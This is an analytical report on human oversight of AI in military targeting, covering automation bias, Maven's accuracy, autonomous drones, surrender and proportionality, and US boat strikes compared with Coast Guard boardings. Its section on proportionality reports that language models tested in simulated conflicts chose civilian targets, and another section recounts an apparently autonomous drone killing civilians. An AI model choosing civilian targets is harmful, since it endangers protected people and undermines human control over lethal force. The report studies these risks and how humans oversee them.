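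In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, the philosophers Wood and Rebera (2026) explain how human approval can fall short of control. The person may not understand the system, may be unable to follow every step that matters, may be too slow to intervene, or may be psychologically unable to do so, for instance because of automation bias. Wood and Rebera also describe a case in which approval works. A program flags someone as a threat, but the reviewer watches the footage, sees that the person is unarmed, and goes no further.

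The experiments support the witnesses' warning better than the campaigners' stronger claim. Participants who couldn't recheck anything did little better than chance after the robot contradicted them, so their approval did little to catch its mistakes. The cadets could see the evidence and resisted wrong advice about nine times in ten. Approval gives control to the extent that reviewers reject wrong recommendations more often than right ones, a difference armed forces could measure.

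### Remedies

Asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the machine's does not always stop them from deferring to it. Participants in all these experiments judged first, and many still switched. Judging first may have reduced switching, but none of the experiments included a group that saw the advice first for comparison. A more certain benefit is that it records disagreements, so a headquarters can refer them to somebody else instead of leaving the reviewer to give way quietly. Where software has picked one picture out of a million, the reviewer's first judgement can cover only that picture.

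The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wants the law to require a readable explanation before anyone acts on an AI recommendation. The evidence for this is mixed. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti as finding that the most effective designs make people think critically about the advice and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

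Showing the age and source of the data is probably safer than showing an explanation, because a reviewer can check and act on "satellite image, 2018". None of these experiments tested this idea. The cadets' response to the testing label suggests that trained people use short statements about reliability. But a date helps only if commanders can't ignore it the way they reportedly ignored the alerts before the Minab strike.

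Training on known errors would have addressed the gap the British inquiry found. Patriot crews could have practised on tracks of friendly aircraft that the software had mistaken for missiles. The West Point results suggest that training helps, but people were not randomly assigned to receive it, and West Point selects its students. Horowitz and Kahn's curve is a reason to avoid short courses that teach people just enough to feel confident.

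Supervisors could also plant known errors among the files that reviewers check. Airports do this with baggage screeners, whose X-ray machines occasionally add an image of a weapon to the scan of an ordinary bag. A targeting cell might include a school labelled as a barracks. More frequent errors should keep reviewers alert, and the command would learn what share of the planted errors its staff catch. A planted error could reach a pilot if reviewers missed it, so the method suits exercises and early stages of review much better than a list awaiting final approval.

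The argument for limiting the number of cases per reviewer is that judgement is a finite resource, as Wood and Rebera describe it. Another article, *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, warns that a pilot choosing from a rapidly produced list could overlook a civilian aircraft wrongly tagged as a threat. Both are arguments, and the experiments can't show what the limit should be because none gave anybody more than twelve cases to judge. It would be easy to test this by having officers review 20, 100 or 300 files in a shift, with the same proportion of planted errors, and seeing when their detection rate dropped. A limit would make sense only where the headquarters sets the pace, since a missile crew can't control how many missiles arrive.

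A second reviewer helps if the two work independently. If each misses 20 per cent of the machine's errors and their misses are unrelated, only 4 per cent get past both. But if the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and half the time accepts it without checking, 12 per cent get through. This is a realistic worry, since the cadets followed a human analyst about as readily as an AI. Separating the reviewers won't help if both are looking at the same outdated picture.

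All of these remedies are hard to evaluate without records. Asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. A useful log would include the machine's recommendation, the reviewer's first judgement, the final decision, the reason for any rejection and the time spent. The rejection rate alone could mislead, because reviewers who reject one recommendation in a hundred may have an excellent system or may not be checking. If they also catch 90 out of 100 planted errors, the system is probably excellent. A command that set a target rejection rate would encourage staff to reject files at random.

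## Can machines tell a fighter from a civilian as well as people can?

It is hard to compare how well people and machines tell fighters from civilians, because the right answers are often unknown. A supervisor can test a reviewer by planting a mislabelled school among the files, because the supervisor knows that it is a school. Planting a mislabelled man is much harder, since the force that photographed him often never learns what he was doing.

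### Five parts of discernment

Telling fighters from civilians takes several abilities, and right answers are easier to come by for some of them than for others.

| Part | Typical question | Is there a right answer? | Can anyone train and score a system on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object | Is that a tank or a tractor? | Yes | Yes, with labelled pictures from the right terrain and weather |
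| Reading behaviour | Is she digging or cutting grass? | Nearly always | In part, if someone checks afterwards |
| Inferring intent | Is he about to attack? | Usually, but the force may never learn it | Poorly, because a strike destroys much of the evidence |
| Recognising surrender | Is he trying to give up? | Nearly always | Yes for staged gestures, less well for a wounded man who can't raise his arms |
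| Weighing harm against advantage | Are these deaths excessive for that gain? | None that everyone accepts | Only on its estimates of harm, or on how often it agrees with a panel of people |

Objects are the easiest for machines to recognise. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows a standard recognition program picking out the markings on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. The paper also calls for software that can recognise signs of surrender and people who are out of the fight, and it rates this group of problems from easy to "difficult, but not impossible".

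*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes using the many combat videos online to train a program to recognise fighters by their behaviour and treat everybody else as protected. That is a good default for civilians, and it fits the legal presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt. But it depends on fighting looking different from civilian activity, and from above, a man laying a bomb under a road looks much like a man mending a drain.

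Intent is harder for a machine to learn because the records are often wrong. Suppose a force kills 100 men who loitered near roads and records 95 of them as insurgents, though 30 of the 95 were farmers. A program trained on those records learns to treat farmers as insurgents, and a test drawn from the same records will count those mistakes as correct answers. If the force had stopped and searched the men instead, it would have discovered that most of the 30 were farmers.

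### How accurate is recognition?

In the best-known comparison between people and Maven, from 2024, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent. Maven's score fell to 30 per cent in snow. These are Bloomberg's figures, as relayed by Kyiv Independent's *NYT*, a summary of American press reports.

These figures concern the easiest of the five parts, and they leave out false positives. Reports on Maven's first months show why that omission matters. Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites an accuracy of about 80 per cent on people, vehicles and types of building after a week of combat trials. But Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that early detections were wrong more than half the time. The two figures may come from different places and versions,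 but they could also both be true of the same program. If it found 80 of 100 vehicles and also labelled 90 rocks and shadows as vehicles, only 47 per cent of its labels would be right.

A program like that can still help. During one American raid in that period, an algorithm detected somebody hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. If a soldier misses 16 tanks in 100, the software misses 40, and their misses are unrelated, together they will miss only about six. The real gain would be smaller, because snow and camouflage make tanks harder for both to detect, and somebody has to deal with the extra false alarms.

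Bad weather hurts a program mainly when its training pictures didn't include bad weather. Soldiers in Probasco's study noticed the algorithms getting worse as the weather changed, and developers were able to improve them quickly. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes the same thing happening in Ukraine in 2022, when Maven's early algorithms were not adapted to snow or tanks and the Americans had companies retrain them overnight.

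An average score can also hide a cluster of mistakes. A classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time might still get nearly every tractor parked under trees wrong. Engineers usually look for such patterns by going through the misclassified pictures by hand. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tried to speed this up at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, with AI models that connect pictures to words. Their method grouped military images by surroundings, but the descriptions of the groups overlapped. One difficulty was that the models had few military images in their training data.

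No newer accuracy figure for Maven seems to be public. CSIS wrote in June 2026 that by all accounts the system had improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gave no error rate. The 60 per cent score is therefore a poor guide to what Maven can do now. Manson found, however, that efforts to have drones recognise targets by themselves had not worked well as of March 2026, although algorithms trained on images of Chinese ships could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. She attributes much of the trouble to late deliveries, infighting and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone.

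People in the programme told Manson that they would accept more errors at sea than in a city. In a war zone that merchant ships have had time to leave, most of the remaining vessels would be hostile, so the same software's flags would be much more reliable. None of these scores measures how well a program separates fighters from civilians in a street. Measuring that would require a test in which soldiers and software judge the same footage of people whose identities were later established. No such test appears to have been published.

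### The case for machines

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the late 2000s that autonomous weapons could eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. He compares them with frightened, angry and exhausted people, and doesn't expect them to be perfect. A 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, which Arkin often cites, found that about one in ten admitted mistreating non-combatants, for example by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Fewer than half agreed that all non-combatants deserved to be treated with dignity and respect.

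A robot has no desire for revenge and doesn't have to shoot first to save itself, so Arkin thinks it could hold fire until it was sure, even if it risked being destroyed. He also expects machines to be better than people at taking in evidence that contradicts what they were looking for. In his design, a separate program called an ethical governor blocks any attack that would break a set of written rules. He wanted to begin with narrow tasks, such as countering snipers, and supported a moratorium until the machines could do better than people.

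The ability to wait is the best part of this argument, but if the robot is guarding a platoon, the delay may put the soldiers in danger.

Larry Lewis, who spent years studying these errors for the US military, supplies much of the evidence that people do badly. A report by the research organisation CNA (2018) draws on his analyses and finds that misidentification caused about half of all the civilian casualties for which US forces in Afghanistan were responsible. In these cases troops hit the people they were aiming at, having mistaken them for fighters. Three incidents went wrong in different ways:

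- In Kunar province in May 2011, soldiers at an outpost saw figures moving rocks on a ridge near a position from which the enemy had attacked before. The outpost had come under attack every day for a week. The figures wore no headscarves, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon on his back. They were girls cutting grass with sickles, who had used their headscarves to carry it. The attack killed one girl and wounded four.
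- In February 2010, snipers shot a man who climbed out of a ditch after a firefight with something in his hand. Afghan police beside the snipers then realised that he was a local farmer.
- The same month, in Uruzgan province, a drone crew followed a small convoy for about three and a half hours. Video analysts reported children, but the crew did not pass this on to the troops on the ground, who believed an attack was coming. Helicopters fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties, and stopped when the pilots saw brightly coloured clothes.

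Arkin's calm robot might have helped most in Kunar, where soldiers who expected an attack thought they saw one. If the snipers had asked the police about the man before firing, a neighbour's knowledge, which no camera could have supplied, might have saved him. In Uruzgan the analysts had seen the children, and a shared screen could have shown their report to everyone. At UN talks in 2017, one observer worried that an autonomous weapon wouldn't notice that an apparent attacker was mentally ill. But CNA points out that soldiers in Afghanistan had several times killed people who seemed to threaten them and turned out to be mentally ill or impaired.

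The "about half" figure is a share of the casualties, so it doesn't give the soldiers' error rate. Nobody files a report each time a soldier recognises a farmer and holds fire, and there may have been thousands of such decisions for each mistake. For the same reason, CNA recommends comparing how often autonomous and ordinary weapons hit the wrong people. It suggests that if autonomous weapons hit them less often, using those weapons might count as a feasible precaution the law requires.

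CNA mainly recommends making judgements earlier, and it doesn't conclude that machines should take over. After 2009, the international force in Afghanistan studied what normal life looked like in an area before operating there and placed snipers in advance so that units would need fewer bombs. Troops then had fewer decisions to make under pressure. The force caused fewer civilian casualties over time, with no apparent increase in its own losses.

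In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, among them an aid worker whose car analysts had followed for hours. Kraus quotes a Maven team member who wrote that the ten would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. This is plausible for one part of the error, because a later review of the footage found a child visible about two minutes before the launch, and software that counted people continuously might have raised an alarm. But the analysts had also mistaken water containers for explosives, and a program analysing the same aerial video could easily have done the same.

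Newer tools search for civilians directly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes two that Palantir demonstrated in 2025. One searches a chosen radius around a target for schools, hospitals and homes, using the no-strike list and any other data the user adds. The other uses AI to search photographs, social media posts and aid workers' reports for signs of people. Palantir's engineers say this can make up for outdated no-strike lists. These are a vendor's claims, and the article gives no figures on how many civilians the tools find or miss. The user also chooses the radius, the data and the number of checks, and a family without a phone may not appear in any of the data.

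David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told the magazine that he embraced such tools. But he would not use them to decide how to stop a Chinese invasion force heading for Taiwan, because he expected thousands of targets a day and few civilians near the most important ones. Militaries may therefore use the tools least in wars that involve very large numbers of strikes.

The philosophers Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, object to Arkin's central premise. They compare autonomous weapons with earlier forms of systematic killing and argue that killing without passion also dehumanises both its victims and the killers. Fear and revenge cause some atrocities, but obedient and unemotional officials have organised others, and a machine lacks pity as well as anger.

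Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, recalls that his team in Afghanistan saw a girl of five or six circling their position with some goats, apparently scouting for the Taliban. The law could be read as allowing them to shoot her, but nobody on the team considered it. In a speech quoted in an article carried by Pulse, Scharre asked how a designer could get a robot to recognise that a lawful act may still be wrong. A programmer could add a rule against shooting children, but would not anticipate every such case. Today's models learn from examples and no longer need a rule for each case, but their behaviour in untested cases is harder to predict.

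### The Rangers who fired on the wrong location

The strongest recent case for human judgement comes from a soldier who made a targeting mistake. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan, in August 2009, twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. The platoon's snipers reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos, who was in command, authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

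Ramos concludes that AI should inform such decisions but never make them. In Ramos's view, autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but in close combat on land AI "structurally cannot replace what a human can do". A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and social cues to work out which. Ramos says a computer only compares pixels with patterns it has learned.

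The story doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Every report people supplied was wrong, and the person who weighed the reports also made the wrong judgement. An autonomous weapon given the same reports would probably have fired too, so the incident doesn't show whether people or machines judge better. Ramos concedes that software which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

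The three reports may also have been less independent than they seemed. Suppose the odds of an enemy at that spot were even at first, and each report was four times as likely if the enemy was there as if not. Three independent reports would raise the odds to 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4). But if the snipers and gunners saw an enemy because the radio had led them to expect one, their reports added almost nothing. The odds would then be about 4 to 1, leaving a one-in-five chance of shooting the wrong people. Software could show a commander which reports come from the same original source, and so could a well-trained intelligence officer.

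The mistake was also of a kind that technology handles fairly well, because the wounded men were Rangers and a force can track its own people. CNA found that the United States had reduced friendly fire earlier and more easily than civilian casualties, partly because friendly units can share their positions using transponders, which civilians don't carry.

The example of the child by the road supports Ramos's position better than the firefight does. It isn't decisive, because the soldiers in Kunar also read context and social cues, and they misread them. The child's safety depends more on how often a program is wrong than on whether it really understands the scene, and only a test can show how often it is wrong. Until somebody publishes such a test, it is reasonable to put the burden of proof on those who want to take the soldier out of the decision.

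Ramos also has an argument that doesn't depend on accuracy. Straight after the shooting, Ramos told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own, which a machine can't do. A commander who switches on an autonomous weapon can still accept responsibility for it, though perhaps with less conviction if nobody could have predicted what it would attack.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

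On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times reported in August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators sent the drone towards a particular petrol station, and its software chose the final target. The software's makers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

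Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, gives evidence that no human was steering the drone. It flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The wreckage contained cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Ukrainian experts said that one computer's unencrypted memory held images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of target to attack. Nvidia confirmed that photographs of the hardware showed its product. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that the product is not sold in Russia but is available from resellers.

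The evidence for autonomy is fairly strong, but it comes mostly from one side in the war. The article did not picture the drone that killed the three people, and the remains that Ukrainian officials showed reporters came from two other drones. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, calls it the first reported use of such weapons against civilians anywhere.

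This attack is a poor test of whether machines can tell fighters from civilians, because nothing in these accounts suggests that the drone was searching for people. Its immediate failure was in navigation. Moffett writes that the victims were running for shelter and were not the target, and argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime. If so, the first error was human, because somebody chose a city petrol station and launched a weapon that nobody could call back when people ran past.

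A pilot watching live video might have seen them and turned away, but could also have chosen to hit them. A UN commission of inquiry found in 2025 that Russian drone operators in the Kherson region had deliberately attacked civilians they could see on their screens.

### Surrendering to a machine

The law forbids attacking someone who clearly shows an intention to surrender. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island off Kuwait waved white cloth at a small unarmed drone that was spotting targets for an American battleship. Near Bakhmut in May 2023, a Russian soldier named Ruslan Anitin gestured to a Ukrainian drone that had been attacking him. Its pilots dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and he followed it to Ukrainian lines. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers with only drones and ground robots. One robot carrying explosives had hit the soldiers'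 position and another was approaching when they held up a cardboard sign. A drone then led them away.

In all three cases, people were watching the video and accepted the surrender. Distant humans don't always do so. According to a US military log that WikiLeaks published, an Apache helicopter crew in Iraq in 2007 recognised that two men wanted to surrender and reported it. A military lawyer advised that the men could not surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed them.

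A program could learn the common signals of surrender, such as raised hands, a white cloth or a dropped rifle, from staged footage. It would have more trouble with a man too badly hurt to move, or with one who pretends to surrender. Arkin's argument about waiting is most convincing when a surrender is doubtful. A false surrender could kill an infantry squad, but a force that sent a robot would lose only the robot. It could therefore set its robots to accept doubtful surrenders that soldiers could not safely accept.

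Many of the drones now in use could not accept a surrender. *From Data to Victory* (Goldman and Grossman, 2026) describes a Ukrainian technique called "pixel-lock", in which an operator picks the target and then hands control to a vision program that keeps the drone on it through Russian jamming. If the targeted soldier raises his hands after the signal is lost, the operator cannot stop the attack. Software that recognised surrender and broke off the attack would be an improvement, even if it missed some surrenders.

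### Can a number settle proportionality?

The objection to automating the last part of discernment, weighing harm against advantage, is that the answer isn't a quantity. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* traces the habit of counting in targeting back to the Vietnam War and warns that it can make civilian deaths seem normal. The article also argues that planners must first do everything feasible to reduce the harm, and only then ask whether the rest is excessive. If a program starts by giving them an estimate of, say, twelve deaths, they may skip the first step.

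Commanders already use numbers to limit civilian harm, though. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes a "non-combatant casualty value" that the US military has used as a threshold for acceptable civilian harm. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed the defense secretary's approval for any air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that summer that they had proposed more than 50 such strikes and received approval for all of them. Deptula recalls much stricter limits in Syria in 2015, when some targets required certainty that no civilian would be harmed and approval could take over 45 days. In Gaza, the Israeli army reportedly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept for one Hamas operative from one to 15.

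So the reply is right that numbers are in use, and the law requires an estimate of some kind because it judges commanders on the harm they expected. But these limits came from people, and they changed with the politics of each war. The estimate itself is a matter of fact:

expected deaths = the sum, over everyone who might be there, of (chance of being present × chance of dying if present)

If twelve people live in a building, each is at home half the time, and the bomb would kill 40 per cent of those inside, the expected number of deaths is 12 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2.4. Investigators can check such estimates against later death counts, and a program might well estimate better than a tired planner. But a one-in-ten chance of killing 24 people at a wedding also gives 2.4 expected deaths, and a commander might reasonably treat the two strikes differently.

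A threshold for expected deaths is fairly harmless when it only determines who must approve a strike. It becomes dangerous when staff treat it as permission and accept 14 expected deaths because the limit is 15. Automation would make that easier, since software can apply a limit thousands of times without anyone having to think about it.

Researchers have begun to test language models on such choices. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* had several models choose targets in simulated conflicts. All of them chose some civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Those models are now well out of date, and newer ones may choose fewer civilian targets. Testing serving officers in the same simulations would help show how the models compare with people.

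In 2010 Houston Cantwell, flying an F-16 over Afghanistan, saw a US Army convoy come under fire from buildings in a town. The law and the rules of engagement allowed him and the other pilot to bomb the buildings. They held off because their 500-pound bombs would have destroyed nearby houses, no vehicles were exploding, and a gunship with more suitable weapons was on its way. The gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions. A program could have reported all of those facts, perhaps sooner, but it could not have shown that protecting the townspeople's lives justified 15 more minutes of risk to the soldiers.

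## What does boarding a vessel reveal that watching it does not?

A force that has followed a suspect boat for hours may know where it came from, its speed and roughly how many people it carries, but not why they are aboard or what is under the tarpaulin. The US Coast Guard has long stopped and boarded such boats to find out. Since September 2025, the US military has also been destroying suspected drug boats from the air in the same waters, so the two methods can be compared.

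### How the Coast Guard stops a boat

The smuggling routes through the eastern Pacific and the Caribbean cover about 6 million square miles, according to *Actions Needed to Improve Maritime Interdictions* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. A joint task force in Key West, Florida, searches this area with ships, surveillance aircraft and intelligence from several countries. When it finds a suspect boat, it hands the case to a law-enforcement agency, usually the Coast Guard. Coast Guard teams also travel on Navy ships, because US law generally bars the Navy from police work.

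The War Horse, a news site that covers the US military, describes an escalation from spoken warnings to warning shots, then shots at the engines, then a boarding. The force learns something at nearly every step and can stop at any of them.

| Step | What the force can learn | How it can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | That a boat is there, and perhaps a tip about its cargo | Leave it alone |
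| Tracking | Course, speed, engines, rough number of people | Break off, or pass the case to another country |
| Hailing | The flag and last port the crew claim, and whether they slow down | Accept the answer |
| Warning shots | Whether the crew still refuse to stop | Hold fire and keep following |
| Disabling fire | Little, unless bales go over the side | Cease fire once the boat slows |
| Boarding | Who is aboard, in what condition and with what papers | Apologise and leave |
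| Search | Whether there are drugs, weapons or hidden compartments | Release the boat and crew |
| Custody or release | Names, phone contacts, employers | Let the crew go, or send them home |

Hailing a boat lets the crew supply some of the evidence. A boat that turns away from an unknown aircraft may be fleeing the law or just strangers. If the crew can see a marked ship, hear an order in Spanish and still run, an innocent explanation becomes less likely, though a fisherman might still run for fear of pirates. The crew's answer also helps settle whether the Coast Guard may board, since that depends largely on the boat's flag.

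Firing at the engines is dangerous because the person steering often sits close to them. Even so, the Coast Guard used no lethal force against the 212 suspected smuggling boats it stopped between 1 September 2024 and 7 October 2025. It used warning or disabling fire, or similar non-lethal force, on 105 occasions, so at least 107 boats stopped without it. *Coast Guard Did NOT Report 21% Of Suspected Trafficking Boats* (Malashenko, 2025) reproduces the Coast Guard letter to Senator Rand Paul that contains these figures.

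Once aboard, the team can question people separately and compare their stories. A passenger may explain something that hours of video could not show, for instance that he paid for a lift and has never met the captain. A smuggler can still go free if the crew threw the cargo overboard during the chase or hid it behind a false bulkhead.

### What software and uncrewed craft can do

AI helps most at the first step. Large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, and software can compare those broadcasts with radar and satellite images to find vessels that aren't broadcasting. A missing broadcast is only a reason to look more closely, since international rules don't require small boats to carry the equipment.

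An unnamed official told Katrina Manson that the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that US forces used against Iran, had helped to detect, classify and ultimately intercept more than three dozen suspect vessels, the newsletter writer theiceman reports in *Why won't the Pentagon say if it's using AI*. The official's agency, which analyses satellite imagery, could classify a vessel three times faster than a human analyst. US Southern Command (Southcom), the military headquarters for Central and South America and the Caribbean, also used Maven to find a drug-running vessel that a team later boarded. In that case the software narrowed the search area and people checked the result.

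Uncrewed craft have so far been used mainly for watching. The online encyclopedia article *Operation Southern Spear* describes Navy plans to monitor the Caribbean and Pacific with uncrewed vessels from the company Saildrone. The plans also included "small robotic interceptor boats". General Francis Donovan, who took over Southcom in February 2026, told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) that he wanted to develop an almost autonomous system to monitor the sea, partly with large uncrewed aircraft based in Florida.

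An uncrewed boat could presumably follow a suspect vessel, shine a light on it and hail it through a loudspeaker in the crew's language. With a gun, it could also fire warning shots. No public account of these projects shows an uncrewed boat boarding or searching a vessel, which would mean climbing onto a pitching skiff, opening hatches and noticing that a passenger is afraid to speak in front of the captain. For now, its best use is probably to stay with a suspect vessel until a cutter, one of the Coast Guard's larger ships, can get there. That would allow more boardings despite the shortage of cutters, which is one of the Coast Guard's main problems.

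### What the searches find

The letter to Senator Paul also gives the results of the interceptions:

| Where the Coast Guard stopped the boats | Boats | No contraband | No contraband and no apparent federal crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 212 | 41 (19%) | 24 (11%) |
| Caribbean | 69 | 14 (20%) | 11 (16%) |
| Off Venezuela, included in the Caribbean | 14 | 3 (21%) | 2 (14%) |

Malashenko shows that about four in five of the boats stopped off Venezuela had contraband. Some social media posts reversed these figures and claimed that 79 per cent had no drugs.

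The letter doesn't list the offences on the other 17 boats without contraband. Refusing to stop and dumping cargo to prevent its seizure are both federal crimes, so some of the 17 crews may have been smugglers who got rid of their load in time. The 24 boats with no apparent offence are therefore the safer minimum count of crews that had done nothing wrong.

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, the Coast Guard disrupted drug runs in 91 of 125 interceptions and found no drugs in the other 27 per cent, according to PolitiFact. The share without drugs was 41 per cent in 2021 and has fallen every year since. It is unclear how the Coast Guard counts a boat whose crew threw the drugs overboard, and a government review of the 2021 to 2023 data found that the records didn't accurately reflect every interception.

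Despite these flaws, the figures are the best available measure of what boarding adds. The Coast Guard had intelligence about many of these boats, had watched them, and had decades of practice in telling smugglers from fishing crews. When it boarded, it still found nothing in about one case in five in one period and more than one in four in the other, and so could let those boats go.

### The strikes

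The first US strike, on 2 September 2025, killed 11 people. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) reports that by 30 November 2026 the military had disclosed 73 strikes, by UPI's count, and killed at least 246 people, by the Associated Press's. UPI counts 249 dead. The latest strike killed six people in the Caribbean. Southcom called them "narco-terrorists" but gave no names or nationalities and didn't say whether there were drugs on board.

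From April to June 2026, the military struck at least 19 boats and killed an estimated 56 people, while the Coast Guard intercepted 25 boats, seized nearly 21 tons of cocaine and detained 45 people. These figures come from the Lead Inspector General's *Operation Southern Spear* (2026), a quarterly report by Pentagon and other government watchdogs. According to Blackburn's *‘They are murder victims’*, officials told the inspector general that they could not publicly disclose what determines whether the military destroys a boat or the Coast Guard intercepts it.

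It is not publicly known whether AI helped select the boats. Southcom declined to tell theiceman, citing operational security. A source familiar with the operations said Special Operations Command, whose forces carried out the early strikes, was adamant that it had not used Maven. Jesselyn Radack, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, thinks the speed of the campaign and the difficulty of finding small boats point to AI, but this evidence is circumstantial. The US intercepted such boats for decades before Maven existed, and 73 strikes in 15 months is about five a month, which human analysts could easily manage.

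Donovan's testimony also leaves open whether AI was used in the strikes. When a senator asked him to commit to not using AI for the final decision to use lethal force, he described the previous night's targeting process: "There were only humans involved. The data was helping us make decisions." His answer is equally compatible with software having sorted the data and with no AI having been used at all. The strikes are therefore useful for comparing judgement at a distance with judgement on contact, but not for assessing how well AI chooses targets.

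### What watching left open

U.S. Southern Command's *Lethal Kinetic Strike, Feb. 9, 2026* (2026) gives Southcom's usual public case for a strike, which is that intelligence had "confirmed" the boat was on a known smuggling route and was engaged in smuggling. The route is weak evidence by itself, because fishing crews and ferrymen use the same waters. The case therefore depends on the other intelligence, which is classified.

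According to the Lead Inspector General, Donovan told Congress in March that the Pentagon selects targets by what the boat is doing and whether the people on it belong to a designated terrorist organisation. The full list of these organisations is secret. He told the Senate committee that the standard for the final decision was "reasonable certainty, near certainty". Earlier US guidance on drone strikes treated these as two different standards, and his answer does not make clear which one applies.

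The 2 September boat strike shows how much can stay uncertain after long observation. The Intercept's *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (2026) reports that officers watching live video in North Carolina could clearly see 11 people on board, far more than the two or three who usually crew such a boat. William Baumgartner, a retired Coast Guard admiral who used to run drug interceptions in the region, called the number an obvious red flag. A current official, speaking anonymously, said that so many people would waste space and fuel on a cocaine run and create security risks.

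At a classified briefing, Rear Admiral Brian Bennett, a senior officer on the Joint Staff, was asked whether some of the eleven dead could have been victims of human trafficking. "They could be," he replied, according to two people who were there. In later briefings, the Pentagon described one of the dead as a member of a designated organisation and the other ten as "affiliates". Two officials had the impression that a conversation with a member might be nearly enough to make someone an affiliate. Special Operations Command said it was unaware of any allegation that the strikes had killed trafficking victims.

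There were probably smugglers on that boat. The Associated Press found that one of the dead, Luis Martínez, was a local crime boss who moved both drugs and people. But a boarding team, unlike a missile, could have separated him from anyone who had paid him for passage.

Two men survived the first explosion and climbed onto a piece of the hull. The officers watched them for about 45 minutes, with no other vessel nearby and no time pressure. Five people familiar with the briefings said the men had waved, and interpreted this as a signal for help, rescue or surrender. The commander, Admiral Frank Bradley, did not see it as a "two-arm surrender", according to an official familiar with his thinking, and ordered a second strike that killed them. Picking the men up would have settled what they meant, which more watching would hardly have done. The law protects shipwrecked people from attack in any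 case, unless they resume fighting.

After some later strikes, Southcom called in the Coast Guard to look for survivors. The Coast Guard had made ten such searches by the end of June 2026, according to the Lead Inspector General, and had recovered a living person in one of them.

### How many of the boats carried no drugs?

The Coast Guard's results allow a rough estimate of how many of the boats carried no drugs. If each strike hit one boat and the military's suspicions were as reliable as the Coast Guard's, then:

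boats without drugs = number of strikes × share of interceptions that found none

The rate in the letter gives 73 × 41/212, or about 14 boats without contraband. The fiscal 2024 rate gives 73 × 34/125, or about 20. The strikes killed an average of 3.4 people each, so 14 to 20 boats would account for roughly 50 to 70 of the dead. Counting only boats with no contraband and no apparent crime lowers the estimate to about eight. The expected number of boats without contraband would be less than one only if the intelligence were right about the cargo more than 98.6 per cent of the time.

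The rates at which the Coast Guard finds no drugs may overstate how often the strikes hit boats without them. Jonathan Caulkins, a drug policy researcher quoted by PolitiFact, says people "may demand a much higher certainty rate before shooting" than before a search. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, has been heavily involved and may know more about these boats than the Coast Guard usually does. Some of the Coast Guard's empty boats had probably carried drugs until the chase began. Most of the officials who spoke to The Intercept, including lawmakers who had attended briefings, believed the targeted boats were involved in some kind of trafficking.

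But the rates could also be too low. Senator Tim Kaine disclosed in June that the criteria for a strike do not include the presence of drugs, so the military may not be trying to predict what a search would find. Baumgartner thought the first strike's planners knew too little about how cocaine smugglers operate. After reading the classified notifications to Congress, Kaine (2026) wrote to President Trump that the evidence suggested the United States had killed people "who are not involved in narcotrafficking". He couldn't publish that evidence, and the White House replied that every strike had hit designated narco-terrorists.

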